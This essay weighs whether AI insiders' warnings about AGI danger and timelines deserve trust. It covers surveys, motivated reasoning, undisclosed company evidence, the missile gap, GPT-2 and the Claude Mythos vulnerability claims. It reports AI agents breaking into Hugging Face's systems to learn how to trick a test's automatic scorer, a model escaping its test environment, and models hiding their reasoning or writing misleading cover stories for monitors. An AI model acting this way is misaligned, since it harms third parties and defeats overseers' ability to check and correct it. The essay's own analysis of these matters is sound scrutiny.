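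Alexander cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half of those surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander also pointed to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and began warning about AI in 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried about AI and runs a $3 billion AI company.

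This is strong evidence against the claim that company profits created the fear. If profits had created it, academics should be much less worried than company staff, and the head of an AI company should be eager to agree with Hinton. Alexander also listed people who kept warning about AI after leaving AI companies, including Kokotajlo, who refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

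Unconscious bias is harder to rule out by pointing to academics who own no company shares. They can still benefit from the belief that their field is about to transform the world, because it attracts grants and students. Their views also may not be independent, since many of them read the same arguments and hear the same company announcements.

Alexander's evidence also supports a near date less strongly than it supports the danger. The survey result he quoted is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, not when. Coxon's claim was about the end of the decade and Hubinger's was about the next ten years, so an academic could share their concern and still think both timelines are far too early.

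If the reply is right that people who have seen unreleased models are no more worried than academics who haven't, then what the insiders have seen apparently adds little to the case for worry. The comparison is rough, because it sets a 2024 survey beside individual statements from 2026. But a defender of the insiders can't easily argue both that outsiders are equally alarmed and that secret evidence makes the insiders' alarm more credible.

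### Did the warnings come before the companies?

Alexander's next argument was about timing. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. He had no job in technology at the time. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he worried about how to get a growing number of AI organizations to cooperate on safety.

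An executive's shares in 2026 can't have caused a belief the executive already held in 2013. For Amodei, this rules out the simplest version of the charge, that he started a company and then invented a danger to promote it.

An incident at OpenAI makes the commercial explanation even less plausible. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. By Hedley's account, the executive most interested in money saw the safety proposal as irrelevant. But this is one person's memory of one company, from before investors were spending hundreds of billions on AI.

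Money can also affect which beliefs are common at the top of an industry without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers think AGI is near, and that they are ten times as likely as the others to start an AI company, because they see more to gain or can promise investors more. About 53% of the founders will then think AGI is near, compared with 10% of the researchers. Every founder could truthfully say they had held the same view for years, but someone who listened only to founders would still greatly overestimate how many researchers think AGI is near.

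Amodei's concern in 2013 shows that the general fear came before the money. It doesn't rule out that money has influenced the dates, probabilities or policies Amodei has added since, which are the parts of a warning that a motive can most easily affect.

### Would the plot be foolish?

Alexander's remaining argument was that these corporate plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb." An ordinary company wouldn't advertise this way. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagined Ford publishing a report that its F-150 pickups might burst into flames, and explaining that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. Newport used the comparison to criticize the AI companies, but it also shows why Alexander found the plot hard to believe.

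The comparison with a truck that catches fire fails because the fire makes the truck less useful, while the abilities that would make an AI dangerous also make it useful. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant's argument that scaring customers isn't a problem when a company is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". A customer can imagine getting the power while someone else faces the danger, so exaggerating the danger isn't obviously a foolish way to impress investors.

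Exaggeration looks riskier as a way to influence governments. After Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the danger "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a British member of parliament proposed banning "out-of-control" models. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have good reason to avoid provoking these responses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI even asked for regulation and independent testing before release. Their requests are consistent with real worry, but also with Doctorow's theory that they wanted relief from competition.

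Experts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press thought Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of extinction distracted from present harms such as AI in warfare. Anthropic said it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence than a statement because it costs money, but a company about to list its shares also benefits from looking careful.

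Each theory about the companies' motives has some evidence for it, but together the theories fit anything the companies might say, so they can't help anyone decide whether a particular statement is true. Alexander found the same weakness in Taylor's essay in 2019. Under these theories, companies that warn of danger are advertising, and companies that ask for rules want to shut out competitors. If the companies had said nothing, critics would have accused them of hiding the risks.

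### Bias that nobody notices

Alexander's argument about foolishness only counters the claim of a deliberate plan, which Serazio and Seymour, the more careful critics, didn't make. Their charge is closer to motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusion that suits one's interests, often without noticing. People can do that even when the result would look foolish as a strategy.

The belief that would best suit an AI company is that AI is dangerous, that it is coming soon, and that rivals are less careful. Anyone who accepts all of this can regard building AI quickly as a duty. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon thought this had happened at Anthropic, and that the company was racing to superintelligence because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. Taylor's fear of a rival's lead can therefore justify spending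 even when everyone involved is honest.

Alexander has defended a version of this reasoning. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a "plan C" that Alexander wanted to keep available. Under this plan, the good companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, then use the lead to make it safer. Buterin thought this was equivalent to an openly domineering plan for American technology companies to win, because both assume that the speaker is on the good side. The plan could still be right if the rivals are worse. But it gives people at the leading companies a comfortable reason to continue, so they should be especially wary if they find it persuasive.

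Employees of AI companies also have motives to play down the danger. Few people want to believe that their work may kill their families, and an employee who decides that AGI is far off can keep a well-paid job with a clear conscience. Critics of the warnings have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of the criticism after Coxon's resignation because they wanted AI to remain unregulated. One prominent skeptic is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser who blamed the calls to slow down on a "Doomer Industrial Complex."

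Readers who can examine an argument directly have little need to settle these questions. Seymour, for instance, also argued that the goals researchers attribute to language models only describe regular behavior and can't cause anything. Readers can assess that claim without knowing who pays Seymour, but outsiders can't assess an argument that is kept secret.

Better evidence about unconscious bias would come from people who have seen the same things but have different amounts to gain. If employees with large shareholdings gave nearer dates than colleagues who worked on the same models but owned few shares, that would support Taylor. It would count against Taylor if people who left kept the same dates for years afterwards. In 2019 Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. An anonymous survey could detect pressure in both directions, including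 on people who privately expect AGI soon but tell reporters it is decades away.

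## What do AI companies know that the public cannot see?

An anonymous survey could show what employees of AI companies believe, but not whether they have good evidence for it. Much of their evidence comes from AI systems that only the companies can use.

Outsiders who extrapolate from released models are working with old data, which matters more the sooner they expect AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that the best internal models are six months ahead of the public ones. Seeing an internal model might shorten someone's forecast from ten years to nine and a half, a small change, but it would cut a one-year forecast in half. Outsiders can allow for the lag, but they have to guess how long it is.

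Some of the insiders' advantage is only money. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a research run at Anthropic in which a model used 31 million tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) in about 36 hours. Parekh estimated that a $200-a-month subscriber could use about 3 million in that time. At public prices, 31 million tokens would cost about $1,250, which a university could afford, but it couldn't buy access to the model because Anthropic hadn't released it.

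Companies publish many test results, but outsiders often can't tell what the scores mean. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it studied adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests. A model trained on the test answers will score too high, and AGI will look closer than it is.

Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, said in a September briefing that companies' published evaluations might not reflect how they had used their models (Gioino, 2026, *‘We can’t trust them completely’*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged turning off safeguards during tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems. Outsiders who judge a model's risk by its public version may therefore underestimate the risk it poses inside the company.

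Companies also know how they trained their models. After one of those break-ins, OpenAI disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded AI agents for exploiting flaws in their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If training encourages this behavior, later models will probably do it too. Someone who saw only the break-in couldn't tell whether it came from behavior learned in training or a fault that engineers could fix quickly.

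Outsiders also hear about only some of the incidents. OpenAI disclosed six new ones on September 16, 2026 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior, many of them not yet public (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). The cases included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and most had caused no known harm in the outside world.

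The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the companies ran their models. Twenty thousand incidents would be 10% of 200,000 runs but only 0.1% of 20 million. Mills's sources said only that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic published a rate for one behavior. Its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where escaping was the only way to complete the task.

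The most important secret for timelines may be how much AI already speeds up AI research. Suppose AGI would take six more years to build without AI's help. If AI already makes progress 1.5 times as fast, AGI is four years away, even if the speed-up never grows. AI 2027 had to rely on an estimate of this speed-up, whereas a company can at least try to measure it.

Companies sometimes publish the share of their code that AI writes, which is less useful than a measure of how much AI speeds up their research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But AI could write all the code without making research much faster if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

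### Are companies publishing less?

Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 indicators of openness about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The fall in the average score exaggerates how much companies changed. The project changed its indicators in 2025 and raised the standard for several of them, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It also added four companies, which averaged 21.5. The other nine, all of which were also scored in 2024, averaged about 49.

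Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic prepared a report for the project in 2024, but in 2025 Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves. OpenAI's transparency score fell by 14 points, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five, though stricter indicators may explain some of the declines.

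### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (The Next Web and Forlini, 2026) used that report to describe what OpenAI's staff had known and when.

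| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had noticed that models in testing were reaching the internet | Nothing |
| June 27 | On-call staff had received another warning and let the test continue | Nothing |
| July 8–13 | They didn't know that their agents were attacking Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16 | They still didn't know | An AI agent of unknown origin had attacked Hugging Face |
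| July 20 | They had evidence that their own agents were responsible | Nothing new |
| July 21 | They were still investigating | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| August 26 | They had completed a technical report | Staff had seen warning signs in May and June |

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

OpenAI had early warning signs on its own systems, but its staff didn't realize what the signs meant. An employee who said on July 15 that the agents were under control could have been honest and well placed to know, but still wrong. Working at the company isn't enough to make an insider's claim reliable, so a listener should ask what the insider has examined.

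The computer security researcher Thorsten Holz argued in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science* in August, that the most important findings about the most advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. Much of the evidence from tests of unreleased models, and from experiments in containing them, stays inside the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their research models had compromised other organizations' systems. Holz credited the companies for the disclosures, but wrote that nobody outside could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

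Holz's argument is too strong for the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face discovered it before OpenAI did. But Hugging Face couldn't tell who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company didn't know whether the attacker had used a commercial model or one that anyone can download. The argument is more convincing for incidents that affect nobody outside the company. The public didn't learn about OpenAI's May and June warnings until August, when the company chose to disclose them.

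Outsiders could check more once OpenAI gave them records. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been trying to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, then examined about 1,300 transcripts. They told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the test's automatic scorer. This motive is more worrying because companies also use automatic checks to supervise AI. However, OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of July 7–13.

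### The Axios report of November 2026

On November 24, Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed anyone could safely release their companies' most powerful models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

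Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources also disagreed about keeping the best models for internal use.

Researchers often have a model write out its reasoning before it acts so that they can look for signs of trouble. In one of the most specific claims, Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. If so, researchers have less reason to trust a model just because its written reasoning looks harmless. But the sources gave no figure for how often this happened, and once in a million runs would be very different from every day.

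| Claim | Who made it | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more powerful than public ones | Unnamed sources | Mathematical proofs made with unreleased models |
| The models are hard or impossible to contain | Unnamed sources | Incidents that companies have disclosed |
| The models sometimes hide or fake their reasoning | Unnamed sources | Very little |
| Executives may choose profits over safety | Unnamed researchers and employees | What the companies release, and when |
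| AI development is becoming too fast to keep safe | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, on X | That Hubinger wrote it, but not whether it is true |
| New safety requirements could slow releases | An OpenAI spokesperson | Later release dates |

The proofs are the best public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician, with help from an unreleased version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model and without trusting the company. But a proof shows only that the model is good at mathematics, not that it is hard to control.

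The Hugging Face attack is evidence about how well AI companies control their unreleased models, since one took part in it. But it happened four months before the Axios report, in a test where OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards. Newer models may behave differently, and the companies may have improved their security since then.

It is also unclear how many people share the sources' fears. "Many employees" could mean 50 or 1,000, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. Someone can also be familiar with an internal debate without having used the model. Parekh suggested that insiders' public worries may be the next best way to slow AI down when governments don't act. If some sources agreed, they had a reason to emphasize the most alarming evidence, even if everything they said was true.

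The sources came from two competing companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Two dozen people at one company might all have been reacting to the same test, but staff at either one normally can't use the other's internal models. Similar reports from both are therefore better evidence than the same number from one, unless rumors had spread between the companies.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the central claim in their replies to Axios. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. The lack of a denial only weakly supports the sources, because a company accused of exaggerating its models' power to impress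 investors has little reason to play it down.

The report gives an unverifiable warning about risk but no date for AGI. One researcher told Mills that future models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully." Mills also wrote that the internal models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. A reader who believes the whole report should conclude that AI is more advanced and harder to control than it looks from outside, but would still have to estimate how long the remaining progress will take.

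### Do insiders make better forecasts?

AGI forecasts are usually about models that nobody has built yet, and the Axios report suggests that using today's models is of limited help in predicting them. If recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, then working on earlier models hadn't enabled those researchers to predict the breakthroughs.

According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, some AI company employees moderately changed their views on the risk of misalignment (AI pursuing goals that people didn't intend) after learning how their companies train models and handle the problem. Other researchers at leading companies said private information hadn't changed their views much.

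Insiders have a clearer advantage in predicting what their own company will do next. Someone who knows that a large training run has just finished, and how much computing power the next one will use, can probably forecast next year's models better than an outsider. This knowledge helps much less with forecasts for 2035, because the company hasn't decided what it will be training then.

A fair test would be to ask company staff and outsiders the same questions and score their answers, but the available comparisons are less direct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares experts with superforecasters, people with excellent records on a wide range of forecasting questions. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that came due by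 mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But this is weak evidence about AI insiders, because many of the questions weren't about AI, and an expert on AI hasn't necessarily seen an unreleased model.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a later survey, found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Anthropic's mathematician presented the proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year after the survey results came out. If the 60% had been spread evenly over 15 years, the chance of success in the first year would have been only about 4%.

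This result favors people who expected rapid progress, including many company leaders. But someone who always predicts rapid progress will look right whenever progress is rapid, even without secret evidence. The panel also included industry leaders, not only outsiders. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* describes a later round of questions about how AI will affect AI research. Company staff might have a larger advantage on those questions because their employers have the most detailed data.

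The public can at least correct a published survey. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the LEAP panel, because the announcement had misdescribed a question that asked people to predict what others would think. The critic titotal, who had found the bug in the AI 2027 model, published a full explanation of the misdescription.

Company leaders' predictions with specific dates have had mixed results. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Cherny's "pretty much 100%" came ten months later. If Amodei meant code at Anthropic, the one-year prediction came true, though outsiders have to take the company's word for it. If he meant all code everywhere, he was too early. Amodei could also help make the prediction true at Anthropic, because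 the company built the coding tool and employed the programmers.

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who ran the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. By April 2026 AI could outperform leading experts at some tasks, but no company had shown a system that could outperform them at everything. Whether his prediction failed is open to dispute, because Musk could argue that the smartest human can't do that either.

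The more important predictions aren't due yet. OpenAI's chief scientist has set 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher, according to Axios, though a target is not quite a forecast. *The Wire* (2026), part of the prediction-tracking site AI Forecast Ledger, lists Demis Hassabis's 2025 forecast of AGI in five to ten years as pending. In August 2026 the site also reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had again said AGI already existed. Given this disagreement over whether AGI already exists, people may still dispute whether Hassabis was right even after 2035.

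### How the gap can grow

Secrecy about current AI capabilities makes people less willing to believe warnings about future ones. At the GovAI briefing, Chan said, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models." Someone who agrees will doubt a company's reassurances but may also discount its true warnings.

Distrust can then make companies more secretive. A company that publishes a bad result, such as Anthropic's 1.5% figure, gives critics something to quote and may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. After OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, 15 states told it to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. These demands may have been justified, but they give other companies a reason to say less about their own incidents.

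Public pressure can lead companies to disclose more. In July, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman wanted the company to publish a detailed transcript of the attack. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also asked for far more detail. On July 21, OpenAI had said it would share more details when its investigation was complete. On July 24, as calls for disclosure grew, it promised a technical report. The requests may have contributed to that decision.

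Toner also wanted to know how AI companies use AI internally, beyond pre-release testing. The law does not always cover this use. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, but The Next Web points out that the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market. A company could therefore have less to report if it keeps its most dangerous model internal than if it sells it. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release.

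The gap between what AI companies know and what the public can see would matter more if companies stopped releasing their best models, as some at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing in November. Outsiders can now test many advanced models after a delay. Without those releases, the public might still be judging AI by 2026 models in 2028, with no way to tell how far those models were behind the companies' latest ones.

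Voters and legislators would have to decide whether to restrict training or prepare for AGI. They would depend heavily on executives who wanted to continue and employees who wanted to stop, and they couldn't check either side's account. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) called this kind of gap "verification asymmetry". Jake Taylor, who helped establish the US government's AI safety effort in 2023 and now runs an AI company, wanted the government to publish some of its tests of advanced models. The benchmark the government uses to decide which models are "covered" under a federal executive order is classified.

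## How did earlier warnings with withheld evidence turn out?

In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap". He said the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The best evidence was secret, so voters could not check it, and the officials who had seen it disagreed. Much of that evidence has since become public.

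### The missile gap

The alarm began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962. According to Military Wiki, the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that classified intelligence pointed to as many as 1,500 Soviet missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. In *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an official involved at the time recalled newspapers reporting that the Soviets had hundreds of working launchers.

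The government kept its evidence secret to protect how it had been gathered, including by U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union. The flights had found no ICBMs ready for use, though they had covered only part of the country. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap but couldn't fully explain why without revealing the flights. Some of the secret evidence was reassuring, and anyone who assumed it must be more alarming than the public evidence was mistaken.

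The intelligence services also disagreed among themselves. Air Force officers expected many more Soviet missiles than Army and Navy officers did. Robert McNamara, who later became Kennedy's defense secretary, said Kennedy had received the Air Force's inflated figures from a fellow senator, Stuart Symington. People who hear only what someone chose to leak can easily mistake one side of a secret disagreement for the consensus.

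They also couldn't tell how thin the evidence was. An official paper filed with the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) called it an "unpleasant fact" that nobody knew exactly how many ICBMs the Soviets had, or how many they would have by 1963.

American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and the coverage improved the following summer. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also supplied documents about problems with the Soviet missile program. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, this material had little immediate effect on the estimates because it clashed so badly with what analysts expected and because they weren't yet sure they could trust Penkovsky.

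In September 1961 the analysts issued a new estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. Early in 1960 the agencies had expected 140 to 200 missiles by the middle of 1961. Even the new figure was probably too high, since the number usually given today is four. The CIA (1975) credited spies and intercepted messages, as well as photographs, with closing the "information gap".

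| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Intelligence agencies | 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| 1959 | Joseph Alsop | Up to 1,500 by 1963 |
| Early 1960 | Intelligence agencies | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| May 1961 | CIA | 200–400 by mid-1964 |
| September 1961 | Intelligence agencies | 10–25 at the time |
| Later | Intelligence agencies | 205–235 in mid-1964 |

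One of the longer forecasts did much better. In May 1961 the CIA thought the Soviets would probably have 200 to 400 launchers by mid-1964, and a later estimate published by the State Department was 205 to 235. The Soviets did build hundreds of ICBMs, as the warnings had said, but years later than the most alarming forecasts predicted. By then the United States had several times as many.

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and explains that people were comparing the missiles they expected the Soviets to build with the ones the United States had planned so far. Even without access to secret information, anyone could have spotted part of the mistake, which was to overlook that the United States might change its plans.

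McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the White House disowned the remark. The public got a clear official correction that October, when McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, described American superiority in a speech. This was four years after Sputnik and almost a year after Kennedy won the election. The estimates themselves stayed secret for decades.

### GPT-2

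OpenAI's warning about its GPT-2 language model took only nine months to test. In February 2019 the company announced that GPT-2 could continue almost any passage in fluent English. It published a paper and released a small version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk.

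OpenAI explained this reasoning openly and called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. But outsiders didn't have the model, so they couldn't judge the danger for themselves. Many researchers thought the company was exaggerating to get attention, and complained that it was making its work hard to reproduce. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, titled a blog post about the episode "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues".

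The company released larger versions in May and August and looked for misuse after each one. In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model. They estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. After their release, OpenAI's secrecy could do little to keep such a model from anyone with modest funds.

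OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Its claims about what the model could do had held up fairly well. In an experiment by outside researchers, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Other researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused it.

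Nine months is a short time to look for misuse, and machine-written spam can be hard to recognize. But if GPT-2 had been as useful to propagandists as the most alarming headlines implied, some would probably have tried the versions already available. The broader worry proved more accurate, since by 2024 OpenAI was closing accounts that had used its much more capable models in covert propaganda campaigns. As with the Soviet missiles, the danger was real but came later than the warning suggested.

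Critics still use GPT-2 as evidence that AI companies advertise through fear. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* cites OpenAI's behavior in 2019, before Dario Amodei left the company, as an early example. OpenAI's full release of GPT-2 counts somewhat against this view, because a company that wanted only to look powerful would have gained little by letting everyone see how limited the model was.

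### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how attackers could exploit them. It gave the model to about 50 organizations through its Project Glasswing program, so that they could fix important software before other companies built similar models. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

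Anthropic also withheld the details of nearly all the flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, explained in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99% of them were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. They admitted that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hash commitments, which would later let readers check that the company had the evidence in April.

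This is a stronger case for secrecy than most because publishing the details becomes less dangerous over time. Once developers have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, publication does little harm.

The claim that thousands of the flaws were serious relied on a small check, in which outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the remaining reports were equally accurate, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands rated high, the next level down.

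Tom's Hardware criticized Anthropic for basing such a large claim on "just 198 manual reviews". The bigger problem is that the sample probably wasn't random, because Anthropic sent its most severe findings to reviewers first. A random sample of 198 would have a margin of error of only about four percentage points around 89%, whether the full set contained a thousand reports or a million.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie raised a better objection in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They wrote that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel" without disclosing how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. A model that reports a thousand real flaws and a hundred false ones is very useful, but if it reports a hundred thousand false ones, experts may never find the real ones. Schneier and Lie still thought Anthropic seemed to be trying to act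 responsibly.

### Were the flaws real?

Six weeks later Anthropic supplied much of the missing information. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical.

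So the model rarely invented flaws but often exaggerated them. The 62.4% is also far below what readers would have expected from the 89% agreement in April, which suggests that the first 198 reports weren't typical. Still, 62.4% of 6,202 is nearly 3,900, so the claim of thousands of serious flaws holds if the unchecked reports were about as good as the checked ones.

The software's maintainers rated flaws as less severe than Claude did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, looked at flaws that both had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers know better than an outside reviewer how people use their software, though they may prefer not to call their own mistakes critical.

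The flaws were repaired slowly. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, gave the company's count of repaired flaws as 97. By November 2, the count had risen to 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Share of reviewed flaws that were real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
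| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had repaired | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models, not only Mythos. Anthropic's 94.2% figure counts real flaws that somebody else had already reported and ones that maintainers don't intend to fix. It doesn't cover the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything.

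Critics saw the low number of repairs as a sign of hype. In June, Schneier (2026) found "something fishy" in the data and objected to being told "trust us" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. Schneier also said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that Schneier couldn't know that either without the unreleased data.

Anthropic attributed the low repair rate to AI finding flaws faster than people can repair them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked the company to slow down. This explanation is plausible, and in May most of the reports were also very recent. By November their recency was a weaker excuse, but maintainers had still repaired only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The low rate could mean that maintainers were overworked or that the flaws were unimportant.

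The public records were also confusing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 repaired flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, about a third of the 629 on the company's summary page. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. A duplicate can still be a real flaw, but it isn't a new discovery if someone else has already reported it.

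VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence about whether the danger was real, because attackers are not known to have exploited most catalogued flaws, and Anthropic was reporting these so that maintainers could fix them before attackers used them.

The best evidence about quality comes from maintainers who examined every report they received. Daniel Stenberg announced in May, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), that Mythos had found one flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Garrity counts five reports in the same episode, of which one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false. However, curl was an unusually hard test because its maintainers had already searched it with several other AI tools.

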